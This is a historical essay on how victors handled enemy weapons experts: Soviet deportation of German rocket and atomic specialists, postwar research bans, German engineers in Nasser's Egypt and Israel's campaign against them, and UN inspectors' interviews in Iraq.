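For more than a year after the war, the Soviet Union did much of its work on German weapons in Germany, which made Soviet officials nervous. In May 1946 an artillery officer complained to Ivan Serov, who ran the Soviet secret police in Germany, that the Germans in the rocket programme were also learning about the missiles meant to follow the V-2. RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow* gives further reasons for moving the work. The work was exposed to Western intelligence, it was rebuilding German military industry, and it broke Allied agreements on disarming Germany, so the other powers could have demanded inspections. The deportation was therefore partly meant to disarm Germany, as well as to get hold of its experts.

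A decree of April 1946 required the Soviet aviation ministry to bring over 1,400 German engineers and workers. Another, in May, ordered the rocket work in Germany to stop by the end of the year. Serov planned to collect everyone across the zone at the same time, so that fewer could escape. About two weeks before the operation, he received a list of some 2,200 people, grouped by the ministry that would get them. The table compares the numbers on that list with the historian Matthias Uhl's count of the people the Soviet Union actually moved.

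| Receiving ministry | Main fields | On Serov's list | Moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation industry | Aircraft, jet engines, cruise missiles | 1,250 | 1,385 |
| Armaments | Rockets | 500 | 515 |
| Communications | Radar and radio | 350 | 358 |
| Shipbuilding | Gyroscopes and navigation | 25 | 62 |
| Agricultural machinery | Solid-fuel rockets | 30 | 27 |
| Others | Chemicals, light industry, film, oil | None listed | 205 |

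Uhl counts 2,552 specialists and 4,008 family members. Mick puts the number of experts at some 2,300 for that night and about 3,000 from 1945 to 1947. More than half of them came from the aircraft industry, although the rocket engineers are much better known.

In the early hours of 22 October 1946 about 2,500 police officers, with soldiers, went to the specialists' homes and told them to pack. In Dessau the telephones were dead and public transport had stopped. Soldiers carried the furniture to trucks. Helmut Gröttrup's wife, Irmgard, tried to slip out of the back door and met a soldier with a gun. The Soviet officers who had earlier assured the couple that they would never have to go to Russia now promised them a larger flat, but could not say when they would see Germany again. Wives could stay behind unless their husbands insisted on taking them, and a few did. The rocket engineers' train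 took more than 24 hours to leave Bleicherode and reached Moscow on 28 October.

Most of the deportees had joined the Soviet-run laboratories in Germany by choice and regarded the deportation as a breach of contract. The British representative in Berlin, supported by the Americans and French, complained that it violated labour law and human rights. The Allied Control Council, through which the four powers governed Germany together, postponed discussion because its members could not agree on whether people had gone voluntarily. Gröttrup wrote a protest on the train. Soviet officials returned it in December, replying that their country had a legal right to use Germans for reconstruction and warning that he might end up in the Urals if he did not cooperate.

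In Moscow the ministries haggled over the specialists as they did over the oscilloscopes. Gröttrup called it a "cattle market". As many as 30 of his former colleagues had gone to other ministries, and people he did not know had joined his group. He got only some of his colleagues back. If a weapons team's skill depends partly on its members working together, the Soviet Union was damaging the expertise it had just seized by splitting them up.

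### Copying the V-2

RussianSpaceWeb counts 177 deported rocket specialists, of whom 24 had doctorates and 71 had engineering degrees. A broader count gives 302 people with knowledge of rocketry. Most of the 177 specialists, 136, worked for NII-88, a new missile institute at Podlipki outside Moscow. The institute sent 73 of them to a branch on Gorodomlya, an island in Lake Seliger. Another 23 went to the engine designer Valentin Glushko.

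Soviet engineers had already learned a lot by then, because they had worked beside the Germans in Thuringia for more than a year. At Podlipki the Germans helped to document the V-2 in Russian, organise production and prepare for flight tests. NII-88 occupied a half-abandoned artillery plant without enough tools or even tables. Equipment from Germany rusted in the snow beside the railway, and many blueprints had gone missing on the way or ended up with other ministries.

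The first V-2 launch from the Kapustin Yar range, north of the Caspian Sea, took place on 18 October 1947. One of the early rockets missed its target by about 180 kilometres, and two Germans, Kurt Magnus and Johannes Hoch, played a large part in finding the guidance fault. Each of the 13 Germans at the range received a bonus of 15,000 roubles. War on the Rocks treats these launches as evidence that the programme still depended heavily on German guidance specialists. But in the autumn of 1948 Soviet crews launched the R-1, a copy of the V-2 made from Soviet materials, with no German present. Copying the missile had taken more than three years, even though the Soviet Union had V-2 parts and thousands of people who had worked on it.

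Before the Germans arrived, Soviet officials had planned to isolate them. On 31 August 1946, seven weeks before the deportation, the armaments minister set up the Gorodomlya branch to employ German engineers while keeping them away from the rest of NII-88's work. One reason was secrecy, since the Germans would go home one day and could describe what they had seen. Another was that Sergei Korolev, who led the institute's work on long-range missiles, wanted to build up his own team. Chertok, who had favoured bringing the Germans to Russia for a while, recalls in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* that Korolev saw them as potential competitors.

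The Germans soon noticed that information flowed only one way. In April 1947 Gröttrup stopped work, partly because he could find out so little about the institute's work, and he did not return full time until July. That summer his team designed the G-1, a radical improvement on the V-2. Its fuel and oxidiser tanks carried the flight loads, which saved weight. In September, sixty officials, officers and scientists reviewed the design, approved it and asked for more detail. Later German designs got the same response. Nobody in authority meant to build the G-1. Korolev was already working on his own successor to the V-2, which Soviet factories could build more easily.

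By January 1949 all but two of the armaments ministry's 172 Germans were on Gorodomlya island. Within two years most of them were passing the time with sport, gardening and reading. The Germans in Glushko's group went home in 1950. Those on Gorodomlya followed in three batches between December 1951 and November 1953, with Gröttrup in the last.

Historians disagree about how much of the German specialists' work was used in later Soviet missiles. Chertok thought very little was, but he had worked on those missiles and had an interest in saying so. The German researcher Olaf Przybilski sees German ideas in several later designs because of resemblances, but these are weak evidence when engineers on both sides face the same physics. Asif Siddiqi, a historian of the Soviet space programme, calls the German work of 1945 and 1946 an essential catalyst. The common view that German influence was marginal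 after 1947 seems right for complete missiles but is less certain for engines, because Glushko drew on German ideas for increasing thrust while he was improving the V-2's engine.

### German scientists and the Soviet bomb

German scientists contributed much more to the Soviet atomic project. Its first recruits had arrived in May and June 1945, more than a year before the mass deportation, and some had wanted to come. Gustav Hertz doubted that he could compete with American physicists and did not want their charity. Heinz Barwich was unemployed, with three small children and a fourth on the way. Manfred von Ardenne agreed in writing to continue his research in the Soviet Union and flew to Moscow to settle the terms. Ten minutes after he left for the airport, nearly 100 soldiers arrived to pack up his private laboratory in Berlin.

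Riehl had less choice. At Elektrostal, east of Moscow, he and about a dozen other Germans set up a uranium plant in an old munitions factory, using equipment from his former company. The Soviet Union had made its first kilogram of uranium metal only in the autumn of 1944. By the middle of 1946 the plant was making a ton a month, and it later supplied fuel for the reactor that produced the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb. Riehl's group also had to learn, and took a better way of purifying uranium from the US government's published history of its bomb project.

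The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957) credits this group with probably speeding up Soviet production of uranium metal by 6 to 12 months. It also rates highly the German work on uranium enrichment at Sukhumi, on the Black Sea. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb needs. In gaseous diffusion, the method the Soviet Union chose, pumps push uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, and the lighter uranium-235 gets through slightly faster. German teams developed barriers that worked at higher gas pressure, which could multiply a plant's capacity by 2 to 2.5. When the first Soviet diffusion plant did not work as planned in 1948, managers sent for Hertz, Barwich and the chemist Peter Thiessen to help repair it.

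Soviet designers followed American plans for the bomb that their spies had obtained, and the CIA found no direct German contribution to the weapon. However, the German work freed Soviet scientists to concentrate on it. All-Soviet teams also studied the same problems as the German groups, received their results and seldom sent anything back.

Oleynikov's conclusion that German resources saved the Soviet project up to five years looks too high. His figure covers materials as well as people, including 300 tons of uranium compounds that Soviet search teams found in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, thought this uranium had saved a year. Adding the CIA's estimate of 6 to 12 months for Riehl's metal gives two years at most, and German instruments and electronics would have to account for the other three.

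The CIA may have overestimated the Germans' contribution too. German scientists had helped design a plant at Norilsk, in the far north, and in 1957 the agency believed it had greatly increased Soviet output of heavy water, a material used in some reactors. According to Soviet accounts published later, the plant filled with foam because its ammonia was dirty, ran irregularly and closed after an order in 1962. A saving of one or two years seems more likely, and much of it came from the uranium itself.

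### Whether force works as well as a contract

The difference in their work explains better than isolation alone why the rocket engineers achieved less than the nuclear specialists, who also lived under guard and learned little about Soviet research. Riehl ran a factory and sat on the council that planned uranium production, so he could see whether his methods worked. Gröttrup's team spent years drawing missiles that nobody built. Willingness does not explain the difference. Riehl went under duress, yet he became one of only two people at his plant to receive the title Hero of Socialist Labour. Max Vollmer, who probably went without much reluctance, spent years on the heavy water plant at Norilsk.

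Von Braun's team, which went to the United States under contract, did far better than Gröttrup's, but Mick points out that this was not inevitable. In 1946 the rocket engineers in the Soviet zone had better working conditions than von Braun's, and Gröttrup had more influence than von Braun over his own work. The United States had no plan yet for what should follow the V-2, which left room for von Braun, while the Soviet Union had Korolev. Part of the gap therefore came from what each country wanted its Germans to do, and would have existed even if Gröttrup had gone to Moscow voluntarily.

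Compulsion harmed the work more slowly, because the specialists could not leave. For the first two or three years many of them worked hard, believing that success would get them sent home. Instead they received bonuses and then new targets. Many decided that good ideas only lengthened their stay, and after 1949 leading scientists began to turn down new responsibilities. They were often right. When Gröttrup and most of his group refused to work on an anti-aircraft missile, the few who agreed moved to another laboratory and came home several years after the others.

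Threats did little to stop scientists from holding back ideas. The authorities could punish an open strike, and they sentenced Karl-Heinrich Riewe, who led one at the reactor laboratory in Obninsk, to 25 years in a labour camp. But they could not tell a scientist who had run out of ideas from one who was withholding them. High pay did not solve the problem either. At NII-88, a German engineer with a degree earned 4,000 roubles a month, compared with about 1,000 for the average Russian engineer, and Gröttrup earned more than Korolev. Meanwhile, the Germans' knowledge was going out of date because they could not follow Soviet research, and the ministries came to see them as an expense.

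Forced removal seems to have worked about as well as recruitment for things the Germans already knew how to do, such as building a V-2 or casting uranium. Their captors could check the result, and the job was over before most of the Germans lost motivation. Forced removal worked much less well for producing anything new. The evidence for this is stronger for rockets than for uranium, where some of the most original work, on centrifuges, came from former prisoners of war.

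Specialists who went home would take Soviet secrets with them. The Soviet Union therefore made the leading ones wait between one and five years after their projects ended, so that their knowledge would lose its value. Most of the nuclear scientists spent about two and a half years at Sukhumi on unclassified work before the first of them left in March 1955. Under a programme called DRAGON, which the National Security Archive dates to the late 1940s, British and American intelligence had been identifying the Germans in the Soviet project and trying to learn when they would return.

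The delay did not protect the most valuable secret, a light, fast-spinning centrifuge for enriching uranium. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian whom the Soviet Union had taken from a prisoner-of-war camp, had run the experiments on it. He spent two years in a transition camp in Kiev and went home in 1956. At a conference the next year he realised how far ahead the Soviet work was, and he applied for a patent. American scientists then raised the money for him to repeat his experiments at the University of Virginia. According to Oleynikov, the work of Zippe and his group leader, Max Steenbeck, shaped the enrichment plants of Europe and Japan, and Pakistan and Iraq later used it in their nuclear programmes.

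## Banning weapons work, and the experts who took their skills abroad

The cheapest way for a victor to deal with weapons experts is to leave them in their own country and ban them from their old work, but they can take their skills abroad. The victors of the First World War tried to address this problem in the peace treaty.

### Article 179 of the Treaty of Versailles

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having tanks, submarines, military aircraft or poison gas. Under Article 179, Germany also agreed to send no military missions abroad and to stop its nationals from leaving to join a foreign army, navy or air force or to help train one. The Allies agreed in return not to employ Germans as military instructors, although France could still recruit them for its Foreign Legion. The US State Department's *Recruiting and military training* reprints the article with notes.

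The article had two large gaps. It covered soldiers and instructors but not engineers, so a German who designed submarines for a private company in another country did not violate it. It also relied on the German government, which wanted these people to stay in practice, to keep them at home.

German military know-how survived abroad through both gaps. In 1922 German shipyards set up an office in the Netherlands that designed submarines for foreign navies. Later in the decade the German army trained pilots and tank crews at secret schools in the Soviet Union. *The Versailles Treaty*, from German History in Documents and Images, describes how the army also evaded the treaty at home, hiding weapons and supporting an illegal paramilitary force from the outset. By 1939, according to the US State Department, Germany had military missions in China, Argentina, Colombia and El Salvador.

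### What Law No. 25 meant for a scientist

After 1945 the Allies could enforce a ban without relying on a German government. On 29 April 1946 the Allied Control Council enacted Law No. 25, *Control of Scientific Research*, which banned all applied research of a mainly military nature. It also banned applied research for any purpose in a list of fields that included nuclear physics, aerodynamics, aircraft engines, rocket and jet propulsion, gas turbines and ship construction.

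Basic research was less restricted. A physicist could still study the atomic nucleus, as long as the work was not mainly military and did not need installations that would also be valuable for weapons research. This exception did little for rocket or aircraft engineers, because the law counted testing prototypes and improving a known manufacturing process as applied research.

Only institutes that the zone commander had authorized could do research. They had to register their scientific and technical staff and give notice before starting basic research in a banned field. Every four months they had to send the occupiers a technical report that listed each problem they were studying, the person in charge and the source of funding. The CIA's *Research Establishments* says that American officials could borrow a complete set of these reports from the US zone for 1946 to 1948.

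The Control Council allowed military government courts to sentence offenders to up to five years in prison or up to fifteen years of hard labour, and in serious cases to death or hard labour for life. The head of an institute and the head of each unit within it were responsible for compliance.

These penalties applied only to new work. The Control Council stated that past work on weapons was not in itself a reason to dismiss or punish anyone. A rocket engineer with a clean political record could therefore stay in science, but he had to leave rocketry. Senior scientists who had been active Nazis had to be dismissed whatever their subject, even if it was botany.

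None of the law's eleven articles stopped a scientist from going abroad. The occupying powers could refuse travel papers, but only while the occupation lasted.

### Why a ban can work against denial

A ban takes away an expert's work at home, and sometimes their income too, which makes a foreign offer more attractive. British officials knew this at the time and warned about unemployed specialists. Heinz Peukert, whom Britain had left without work or income, was ready to go as far as South Africa.

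By the late 1950s, poverty explains much less of why experts went abroad. West Germany was prosperous, and the Allies had lifted their bans on aviation research in 1953 and on building aircraft in 1955. But the West German government had promised not to build missiles with a range of more than 32 kilometres, and Austria had almost no aircraft industry. Experts who wanted to build long-range missiles had to go elsewhere, even if they could find good jobs at home.

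Ferdinand Brandner, an Austrian engine designer, was one of the experts who took their skills abroad. He had worked for Junkers during the war, and the Soviet Union then held him for about six years. He had just become technical director of Austrian Airlines when Egypt offered him a job. *Agenten, Wissenschaftler und „Todesstrahlen“* (Riegler 2014), the fullest study of the Austrians in Egypt, quotes him as saying that he and his team went for a great task that finally matched their professional skills. He denied any political motive, but his explanation is probably incomplete, because he had been a Nazi when the party was still illegal in Austria and the Egyptian job made him a millionaire.

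Austrian officials gave a similar explanation. In a briefing paper for a talk with the Israeli ambassador, they argued that technicians who could find no work in their field at home must be free to take it abroad. The argument suited a government that did not want to intervene, but it fits what the engineers said. They left mostly because of professional frustration and high foreign pay, and a government cannot solve those problems just by making sure that everybody has some job.

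### German and Austrian engineers in Egypt

Egypt had employed German military advisers since 1950. An early rocket project under Rolf Engel, a former SS officer, had produced missiles a metre and a half long that were not very effective. After the Suez war of 1956, President Gamal Abdel Nasser concluded that better missiles could put Egypt on equal terms with Israel. In the summer of 1958, job advertisements appeared in German and Austrian newspapers, and two companies owned by the arms dealer Hassan Kamil recruited up to 600 specialists.

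Most of them built aircraft. They worked with several thousand Egyptians in two factories at Helwan, south of Cairo, where former employees of Willy Messerschmitt made the airframes and Brandner's group developed a jet engine. The rocket group was much smaller, with at most 20 Germans at a plant called Factory 333 in the Cairo suburb of Heliopolis. In public debate, people often failed to distinguish the two groups. *Bill Aiming to Check German Scientists in Egypt Prepared in Bonn*, a Jewish Telegraphic Agency report on efforts to stop the weapons work, cites the magazine *Der Spiegel*'s figure of nearly 500 "well-paid German technicians".

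Some of the rocket engineers had worked on the V-2 at Peenemünde. Most came from a research institute for jet propulsion in Stuttgart, which the rocket scientist Eugen Sänger had founded in 1954. According to Riegler, the institute had too many funders and it was unclear who was responsible for what, and Egypt seemed to offer an escape from these problems. Sänger and some of his younger colleagues went to Cairo in 1960.

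A year later the West German transport minister, Hans-Christoph Seebohm, whose ministry subsidized the institute, demanded that it dismiss everyone involved in the Egyptian project. Sänger gave up his work in Cairo and later received a professorship in West Berlin. The others moved to Egypt for good and carried on under Wolfgang Pilz, another rocket engineer from Stuttgart. The threat of dismissal persuaded Sänger, the group's most famous member, to return because he could expect another post, but it cut the others off from their jobs at home. This is good evidence that a sanction at home can work against denial, since its effect depended on each expert's prospects.

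The group built two missiles, with ranges of about 280 and 560 kilometres. Egypt demonstrated them in the summer of 1962 and paraded them through Cairo. Nasser said they could reach just south of Beirut, which put all of Israel in range. Pilz later described the job as a teaching contract, saying that Egyptian engineers had done the practical work in subject teams while the Germans checked it and helped where necessary. In JTA's *German Rocket Expert Says Nasser Will Be Able to Orbit Satellites*, he insists that his work was not directed against Israel and compares it to West German development aid.

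A letter that Israeli intelligence obtained makes this hard to believe. In March 1962 Pilz sent the Egyptian director of Factory 333 an order for parts, including 2,700 gyroscopes, to equip 900 missiles, more than anyone would need for teaching.

It is unclear how many of the experts wanted to harm Israel. *Der Spiegel* wrote in 1963 that the high standard of living had attracted most of them, but that a minority saw Nasser as continuing Hitler's fight against the Jews. Shimon Peres, Israel's deputy defence minister, also thought most were there for the money. A government can hope to outbid Egypt for experts motivated by money, but probably not for the minority.

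### Israel's threats and letter bombs

Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, started by sending the experts threatening letters. When these had no effect, it turned to violence, in a campaign known as Operation Damocles. Riegler lists these attacks, among others:

- On 11 September 1962 kidnappers seized Heinz Krug in Munich. He had managed the Stuttgart institute and then set up a company that bought valves, metal sheets and measuring instruments for the rocket group. He never reappeared, and an anonymous letter later stated that he was dead.
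- On 27 November a letter bomb badly injured Pilz's secretary, Hannelore Wende.
- A day later a parcel bomb exploded in the post room of Factory 333. It killed five Egyptian workers and injured ten.
- On 20 February 1963 a gunman fired at Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics specialist, in his car at Lörrach in southern Germany. The bullet stuck in his woollen scarf.

Some of the bombs came from inside the German community in Cairo. Wolfgang Lotz, a German-born Israeli agent, posed there as a horse breeder and a veteran of the German army in North Africa. The engineers talked freely at his parties. One guest explained the production process for at least twenty minutes while others added technical details, and Lotz then went to the toilet to write it down.

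Many details of the campaign come from books by journalists. Riegler warns that these journalists seldom document what they report and that some are close to the Israeli security services. The evidence is better for the attempt to frighten Paul Goercke, one of the leading rocket experts, because it ended in court. On 2 March 1963 Joseph Ben-Gal, an Israeli, and Otto Joklik, an Austrian, met Goercke's adult children in a hotel in Basel while the police listened in. Ben-Gal told Goercke's daughter that her father would get a chance because he was not a Nazi, but that nobody could guarantee his safety unless he stopped work and returned to Germany by the end of March. The Swiss police arrested both men. The court accepted that Ben-Gal believed his country was in mortal danger, and sentenced each man to only two months in prison.

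Joklik was also the source of Israel's worst fears. He worked for Egypt for about four months in 1962, then went over to the Israelis. He told them that Egypt had two secret projects, one to fill warheads with radioactive cobalt and the other to build two atomic bombs. Israeli experts doubted that either was feasible, but Mossad's director, Isser Harel, took the danger seriously. After the arrests in Basel, the Israeli defence ministry and armed forces reassessed the programme at Peres's urging. They found no evidence of work on weapons of mass destruction and judged Joklik a charlatan. Harel resigned on 25 March 1963.

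The bombs killed Egyptian workers but no German experts. The campaign also strained relations with West Germany just when Israel needed its help in getting the engineers home. West Germany asked Switzerland to extradite Ben-Gal.

### The law that West Germany did not pass

On 20 March 1963 Golda Meir, Israel's foreign minister, told the Israeli parliament that the West German government could not stand idle while Germans were helping to destroy Israel. Until then, the West German government had said it had no legal means of stopping its citizens from signing private contracts abroad.

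Article 26 of the West German constitution forbids acts intended to disturb the peace between nations and requires the government's permission for making, transporting or selling weapons of war. *Waffen aus Deutschland?* (Gray 2016) describes how a 1961 act turned this into a licensing system for heavy weapons. The act did not cover components or joint production with other countries. It also applied only to weapons made in West Germany, so an engineer who built the same weapon in Cairo needed no licence.

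In April 1963, Franz Böhm, a member of parliament who had helped negotiate West Germany's compensation agreement with Israel, drafted a law to close this gap. Germans, including advisers, researchers, instructors and investors, would have needed a permit to work abroad on rockets or on nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Members of all three parties in parliament had already promised to act, according to JTA's *German Deputies Ask Bonn Government to Check Scientists in Egypt* (1963). A month later, JTA's *Bonn Drops Plans to Deter German Scientists from Working for Egypt* (1963) reported that they had given up because leading members doubted such a law would work.

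The idea came back several times, but these efforts produced no law against weapons work abroad. The opposition Social Democrats proposed their own bill, and the government considered taking away the experts' passports. The cabinet rejected one passport proposal, and JTA's *Hit Erhard’s Delay in Taking Stand on Nazi Scientists in Egypt* reports that it was preparing to consider a similar one a few months later. JTA's *Bonn Acts on Israel’s Complaint Against German Experts in Egypt* reports that Chancellor Ludwig Erhard ordered the interior ministry to change the passport rules for Germans doing such work in "troubled areas".

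Officials most often cited the constitution's protection of personal freedom, which was a real obstacle but probably not the decisive one. In April 1963 the economics ministry thought the government could issue a regulation under the existing foreign trade law to make the work punishable, at least for experts who kept a home in West Germany. The Foreign Office would first have had to find that the work disturbed international peace or the country's foreign relations, which it did not want to do.

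It had two reasons, which Riegler documents from its files and those of the chancellor's office. First, West Germany claimed to be the only legitimate German state and wanted no other country to recognize East Germany. The Arab states might do so if West Germany passed a law obviously aimed at Egypt. Second, officials expected Nasser to replace any Germans who left with experts from the Soviet bloc, which would bring Egypt closer to Moscow. In the 1940s the Western powers had tried to keep German experts away from the Soviet Union, but now the fear of Soviet influence was an argument for leaving them in Egypt.

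The Israelis suspected that the legal problems were a pretext, and the economics ministry's opinion suggests that they were at least partly right. The more serious doubt was whether the law would work. A West German court could do little about an engineer who stayed in Cairo, and withdrawing his passport might have made it harder for him to leave Egypt. The law would have worked best on people who meant to come home, who were also the easiest to tempt back with a job.

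Austria refused more openly. Bruno Kreisky, its foreign minister, said that the government had no legal way to stop its citizens from working in Egypt and that he had no plans for a special law. When an Israeli diplomat suggested declaring such work incompatible with Austrian neutrality, an Austrian official replied that neutrality bound the state, not its citizens. Peres asked how smuggling technical knowledge differed from smuggling weapons, and neither government had a good answer.

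### What ended the work

In March 1963, West Germany's cabinet agreed on a less dramatic plan, in which the country's ambassador in Cairo would talk to the leading scientists and the government would look for jobs for them at home. Hans Globke, the head of the chancellor's office, had suggested this as a way around the legal problems.

For the first time since the war, rocket engineers could find interesting, well-paid work in West Germany. The German aviation research establishment was expanding its test site at Lampoldshausen, and the country had joined a European programme, begun in 1962, to develop a rocket for launching satellites. According to Riegler, Goercke, his colleague Walter Schuran and five other technicians left the Egyptian missile programme because of these jobs. Pilz stayed on but gave up in 1965.

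The main wave of scientists leaving Egypt began in the spring of 1964, when about 100 experts left Cairo. The best-documented attacks took place between September 1962 and February 1963. These dates do not fit popular accounts, which often credit the bombs and diplomatic pressure with driving the scientists out by the end of 1963. By the spring of 1964, Egypt had stopped paying some of the salaries and had tried to prevent people from leaving. It had also cancelled its contract with Kamil in a dispute over money, and he told the experts to go home. Pilz's contract was due to run out that summer. JTA's *Five German Rocket Experts Leave Egypt; 500 Still at Work There* reports that Egypt was approving foreign currency to expand the work even as the rocket experts left, so the government had evidently not decided to stop.

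Fear may still have played a part. Goercke had received both a threat and a good alternative, and nobody knows what he would have done with only one of them. The kidnapping of Krug may also have hurt the programme more than the bombs did, because it removed the man who bought its parts. But Pilz, whose secretary had opened the letter bomb, stayed longer than almost anyone else in the rocket group. The jobs and the unpaid salaries explain the timing of the departures much better than the violence does.

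The departures were not the main reason Egypt never had a usable missile. In 1965 the Austrian ambassador learned that the missiles still had no guidance system, the hardest part to make. When the last foreign rocket experts were about to leave in June 1967, the West German Foreign Office heard that the Egyptian technicians did not know enough to continue. Pilz had therefore not taught them the necessary skills in several years, which supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's view that tacit knowledge takes a long time to learn.

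Egypt's aircraft programme achieved little, even though it had a large team of foreign experts and most of them stayed. By November 1961 the Helwan factories had completed 6 of a planned 60 training jets. In 1965 Brandner's engine was still two years from completion and did not fit Messerschmitt's airframe. Egypt had no precision industry to supply the parts, and it was running out of foreign currency. Brandner continued until May 1969, when the government dismissed him and all the remaining Europeans because it had found that importing Soviet fighters was cheaper. Riegler concludes that Mossad's sabotage mattered less than Egypt's weak industrial base, its technical and staffing problems and its overspending. That conclusion is convincing for the missiles too, because the aircraft work at Helwan failed even though the experts there stayed much longer.

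Some Israeli officials had reached a similar view by March 1965. Abba Eban, then running the foreign ministry, thought it would be clumsy to lure the Austrians away or get rid of them, because while they were there Nasser was wasting his money on bad aircraft instead of buying good ones abroad. The case for denial depends on an expert being valuable to his employer, which was doubtful here.

The aircraft workers also needed jobs. In July 1965 Brandner told Kreisky that he was halving his team, and offered him the names of 50 returning foremen and skilled workers whom Austria's state-owned industry could hire. Kreisky passed the request on to the leader of his party. Unlike the rocket engineers, these workers were leaving because their employer no longer needed them.

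Argentina had hired German aircraft designers a decade earlier, while Law No. 25 was still in force and they could not build aircraft at home. Kurt Tank, the chief designer of the Focke-Wulf company, arrived there in 1947, and many of his colleagues joined him. They built a jet fighter, the Pulqui II, which first flew in 1950 but never went into mass production. Argentina also had a scientist comparable to Joklik. Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist, persuaded President Juan Perón that he could produce energy by nuclear fusion. Perón announced in 1951 that Richter had succeeded, and Argentine scientists showed the next year that the claim was false.

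Tank's team broke up without any foreign power bombing or threatening it, after a coup overthrew Perón in 1955 and the new government lost interest. But when foreign programmes ended, some of the experts took their skills to other countries. Engel moved from Egypt to Italy when his rocket project closed in 1957, and Brandner later taught engine design in China. Tank took part of his team to India, where he designed a fighter that the Indian air force put into service.

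## How UN inspectors used interviews in Iraq, 1991–1998

After the 1991 war, the United Nations left Iraq's weapons experts in place. UN inspectors interviewed them about what Iraq had built and relied on long-term monitoring to stop them from building it again. The weakness was that the experts worked for the government whose statements the inspectors were trying to check.

### What the resolutions required

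In April 1991, Security Council Resolution 687 ordered Iraq to disarm. It banned missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and its ban on chemical and biological weapons also covered "all research, development, support and manufacturing facilities". Iraq had 15 days to declare what it had and where. Resolution 707, in August, demanded immediate access to records and required Iraq to stop all nuclear work except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. Resolution 715, in October, approved a plan for permanent monitoring, which Iraq accepted only in late 1993.

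None of these resolutions required Iraq to dismiss its scientists or send them abroad. Missile engineers could stay in their field because shorter-range missiles remained legal. But Iraq had to disclose its research and know-how, and inspectors could question the people who held it. According to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), the right to conduct interviews came from an exchange of letters between the UN and Iraq in May 1991. The letters did not give inspectors any way to make scientists tell the truth.

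### How an interview works as verification

In its final account of Iraq's disarmament, UNSCOM (1999) listed interviews as one of its five main forms of work, along with analysing Iraq's declarations, inspecting sites, studying Iraqi documents and getting information from other governments. An inspector usually cannot tell whether a confident answer is honest or rehearsed, so an interview becomes useful when the answer is specific enough to compare with other information.

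Inspectors first had to find someone in a position to know, who was not always a senior scientist. In 1990 Iraq made botulinum toxin at a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al Dora. UN inspectors visited the plant from September 1991 and took it for a legitimate civilian site. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, the chapter of its official history that reviews the inspectors' methods, points out that the ordinary staff must have noticed the change, because a different organisation had started paying their salaries and new walls had gone up inside the building. The inspectors never questioned them. A question about who had paid their wages in 1990 would have sounded harmless, and Iraq would have had trouble preparing a whole workforce for it.

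The next step was to ask a narrow question. UNMOVIC admits that inspectors often asked vague questions in the hope that the answers would give them a lead, and that this did not work. Asking how much of a chemical a plant used in a month is much better, because the answer is a number that other evidence may contradict.

Inspectors could then compare the answer with several kinds of evidence:

- **Iraqi documents.** In its missile work, UNMOVIC found these more reliable than interviews, because memory and point of view colour what people say. But Iraq could also hide, destroy or forge them.
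- **Procurement records.** More than 200 foreign suppliers had sold Iraq important goods for its chemical, biological and missile programmes, and about 80 branches of foreign banks had handled the payments. Iraq could burn its own copy of a contract but not the supplier's.
- **Samples.** Traces of a banned substance on a piece of equipment are strong evidence. Their absence is weak evidence, especially if somebody has cleaned the site.
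- **Other witnesses.** Their accounts help most when they have not had a chance to agree on a story.

When an answer conflicted with other evidence, inspectors went back and asked about the contradiction. They also held technical seminars and evaluation meetings, at which Iraqi officials and scientists had to explain their work to other specialists.

### The VX investigation

In 1991 Iraq declared that it had done only laboratory research on VX, an extremely toxic nerve agent. *Examples of lessons learned*, an appendix that came out of the work on UNMOVIC's history, describes the evidence that discredited this claim. Procurement data, which former suppliers helped confirm, showed that Iraq had acquired large quantities of the precursor chemicals used to make VX. Searches turned up some records of VX work. Interviews with scientists and technicians helped inspectors find the gaps in Iraq's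 declarations, and defectors added information about efforts to put VX into weapons.

In 1996 Iraq declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes of VX and 60 tonnes of key precursors, and had acquired about 650 tonnes of other precursors. It said it had secretly destroyed all the VX in 1991, along with the records.

Inspectors then had to find out how good the VX had been, since a weak batch that had spoiled years ago was no longer a threat. Iraqi chemists had trouble making VX that would keep, but they also had an intermediate product that could last for months and be turned into VX when needed. Iraq said that an April 1990 batch of this intermediate had been impure and had deteriorated within two days. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq could not give a technical explanation for this.

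Inspectors looked for contradictions like this, but this one did not prove that anyone was lying. UNMOVIC also concluded that the plant's staff had tried to apply laboratory results directly to industrial production and did not understand the problems this caused, so the chemists may not have known why the batch failed. An interviewer cannot reliably tell whether a scientist is hiding the answer or does not know it.

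Physical evidence helped inspectors in some cases. In 1997 they found traces of VX breakdown products on production equipment. They knew where to take samples because they had already established that Iraq had made VX and had identified the plant.

Iraq still denied that it had ever loaded VX into weapons. In 1998 one national laboratory found VX breakdown products on fragments of missile warheads, and Iraq disputed the result. Three laboratories then tested more fragments. All three found signs of a decontamination chemical, and one found a possible trace of a nerve agent, though not necessarily VX. International experts met that October and concluded that the findings did not fit Iraq's claim that the warhead containers had held only alcohols.

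The inspectors never fully accounted for Iraq's VX work. Iraq supplied documents for its work in 1988 but no verifiable evidence for 1990, and VX was still on UNMOVIC's list of unresolved issues in March 2003. The interviews had helped show that Iraq's first declaration was false, but they could not replace the destroyed production records, because no chemist could be expected to remember every batch from years earlier.

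### Rebuilding the staff list

Inspectors could request interviews only with people they knew about. Iraq declared about 200 names for its chemical weapons programme, and inspectors found another 1,400. According to UNMOVIC, they drew on the telephone directory, Ba'ath party records, correspondence, and the programme's scientific, production and financial reports. The correspondence and reports were good evidence because they had been written for everyday purposes, not to persuade inspectors.

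Iraq had declared roughly one in eight of the people whom the inspectors eventually identified. The inspectors' longer list covered most of the estimated workforce and weakened the government's control over who would speak for the programme. Inspectors could ask for a technician whom Iraq had not mentioned and compare his account with his manager's. UNMOVIC recommends looking well below the top managers, at least in missile work, where a shortage of experienced welders and lathe operators had held Iraq back more than any shortage of senior experts.

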